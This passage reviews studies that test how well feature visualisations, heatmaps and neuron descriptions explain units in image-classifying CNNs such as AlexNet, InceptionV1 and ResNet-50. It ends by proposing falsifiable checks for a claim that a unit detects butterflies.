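Gale and colleagues tested this with AlexNet. For each unit, they synthesised 100 images, using a second network to keep them realistic. Five or six people looked at each unit's images, judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

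| Layer | Units for which at least 80% saw a common object | Agreed name matched the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% |
| output | 59.3% | 95% |

The second column covers only the units that passed the 80% threshold. Everyone thought one of these units, conv5.183, responded to dogs. The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

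Gale and colleagues conclude that few hidden units are interpretable, but the question they asked participants doesn't support so broad a claim. They told participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect stripe detector would have failed. The test also missed about 40% of the output units, although each stands for one class by design. If it missed object units in conv5 at the same rate, their true share would be about 7%, which is still small.

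In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two images would excite a unit in InceptionV1 more. Both images were copies of a photograph that strongly excited the unit, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had nine reference images for the unit to help them choose. Each condition had fifty online participants, and two of the researchers also did the task, as experts.

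| Reference images | Online participants correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| photographs | 67% | 73% |
| both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| none | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Synthesised images helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right 63% of the time, and required no knowledge of the unit.

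The blurred photographs are the closest this experiment comes to testing heatmaps. Each reference photograph stayed sharp only in the patch whose removal lowered the unit's activation most, so participants could see which part mattered most to the unit's response. They were no more accurate than people who saw the same kind of photograph without this cue. However, a fixed square is a crude heatmap and may have covered too much or too little of the relevant feature. Performance also varied widely between units, and people did better when the two squares had very different effects.

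Tests of heatmaps for whole networks have also been discouraging. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite one study in which heatmaps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which heatmaps helped only slightly with predictions for new images.

### Whether synthesised images are reliable

A recognisable image can also misrepresent what a unit encodes. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified InceptionV1 so that its units responded normally to photographs, but activation maximisation produced images the researchers had chosen, such as the Mona Lisa. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthesised images with 99.5% accuracy and switched the units between the two behaviours. The network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.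 In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

Ordinary networks are not deliberately manipulated in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations for photographs of a class with those for images synthesised for that class's output unit. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a synthesised image for the crocodile unit largely differently from a photograph of a crocodile. The evidence is weaker for the earliest layers, where photographs of the same class may be little more similar than photographs of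 different classes.

Geirhos and colleagues also found 156 channels in ResNet-50, 0.7% of the total, that were zero for every image in ImageNet's training set. Activation maximisation still produced ordinary-looking patterns for these channels, so a pattern is not evidence that the network uses the unit. Even for active units, the pattern doesn't show what later layers do with them. Geirhos and colleagues cite an experiment by Lehky and Sejnowski in which units that looked like edge detectors signalled whether a shaded surface was convex or concave, which became apparent only from their outgoing connections. A heatmap computed without the later layers likewise can't show what those layers do with a hidden unit.

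The paper's mathematical section explains why a unit's extreme activations reveal so little. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows exactly which images give 0 and 1. For almost all other images, the unit could still stay near 0 or stay near 1. Any prediction for an ordinary image will therefore be off by at least about half the range in one of these cases, so the researcher could do as well by always guessing 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this worst case remains even if the researcher knows that the unit's function is a neural network, or that it only increases with each input. They don't show that typical units are this hard to predict, and they stress that activation maximisation is still worth pursuing.

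### Testing a description on ordinary images

If a unit's extreme responses are a poor guide, a description of the unit should predict its ordinary ones. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ablated each unit in ResNet-50 separately and measured how much the network's result changed for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On average, the 100 images that excited a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. That is about eight times their share of the images, so the strongest responses matter more individually. But a researcher who studies heatmaps for those 100 images sees only a small part of what the unit does.

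A unit's weaker responses can be to different things than its strongest ones. Unit 136 in layer4 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker responses are often to dogs and similar animals, so heatmaps for its top images would show only the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng describe each unit by a weighted list of concepts, such as a large weight for "snow" and a smaller one for "dog". A separate image-and-text model predicts the unit's activation for new images from the description alone. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.12 for descriptions from Network Dissection. In a stricter test, they replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the unit's mean. Their descriptions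 scored 0.07, compared with 0.02 for Network Dissection's. The low scores could be due to poor descriptions, a poor predictor or units that have no simple description, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the last explains much of the problem.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that several common tests all compare a unit's activations with the presence of a concept, and differ mainly in the images and the measure they use. This common form makes their weaknesses easier to see. For example, when raters judge only the images that activate a unit most, a unit for spaniels would get a perfect score for "spaniel", "dog" and "animal".

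*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a broader human test from $108,000 to $720. It compared five automatic methods for describing units in vision models, and the weighted lists of Oikarinen and Weng came first by a sizeable margin. The comparison only ranks the methods, so even the best one may describe a unit poorly.

Tests with human participants still take a lot of work. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a study of two features from a sparse autoencoder, one for bare branches and one for water. For each feature, they saw five images with its activation marked on every patch, named the feature, and then predicted its activation on 16 patches in each of ten new images. This took 25 minutes on average for the two features. The study is a good model for testing unit-level heatmaps because participants have to use what they learned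 from the marked examples to make predictions about new images. However, the researchers discarded responses in which the descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which probably makes the features look easier to describe than they were.

### Testing the claim "this unit detects butterflies"

Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single units and heatmaps relies too much on pictures that feel convincing. They ask researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute, and they show how to strengthen a vague one. The claim that "selective units are the foundation of the network" can't be tested. A testable version is "If selectivity is important, selective units should exist," but finding such units proves little. A better claim predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts which images accuracy will fall on and by how much, and it includes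 a rival explanation that predicts something else.

Applied to a claim that a unit detects butterflies, this approach suggests a series of checks.

| Check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Record the unit on labelled images across its whole range | many butterflies leave it inactive, or many other things excite it as much |
| Sort the images that excite it, including moderately | a second group without butterflies |
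| Make maps for other units on the same photographs | the same map whichever unit is chosen |
| Edit the marked region | the response survives without the butterfly, or disappears when only the background changes |
| Have people predict its response to new images | they do no better than with a simple rule such as "choose the main object" |
| Ablate the unit | butterflies suffer no more than other classes |

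Some Monarchs leave AlexNet's Monarch unit, fc6.1199, at zero, so it already does poorly on the first check. The claim about what it detects also needs more precise wording, because ImageNet has other butterfly classes, such as ringlets and cabbage butterflies, and a butterfly detector should respond to those too. If the unit responds only to Monarchs, "Monarch" is the better label. If it also responds to orange flowers with dark veins, it may detect a pattern that Monarchs happen to have.

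A heatmap is useful for designing the fourth check. If it marks the wings, a researcher can recolour them blue while keeping their shape, or put the orange and black pattern on a cushion. A unit that does not respond to the blue butterfly but responds to the cushion detects the pattern. A unit that detects wings would have produced the same heatmap.

The last check tests the prediction that ablating fc6.1199 lowers accuracy on Monarchs more than on other classes, and more than ablating equally active but less selective units does. The rival explanation is that the network recognises Monarchs by a combination of units. To test it, the researcher would find the combination that best separates Monarchs from other images and remove only that component of the layer's activity. If this lowers accuracy on Monarchs much more than ablating fc6.1199 does, the network relies more on the combination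 than on the unit.
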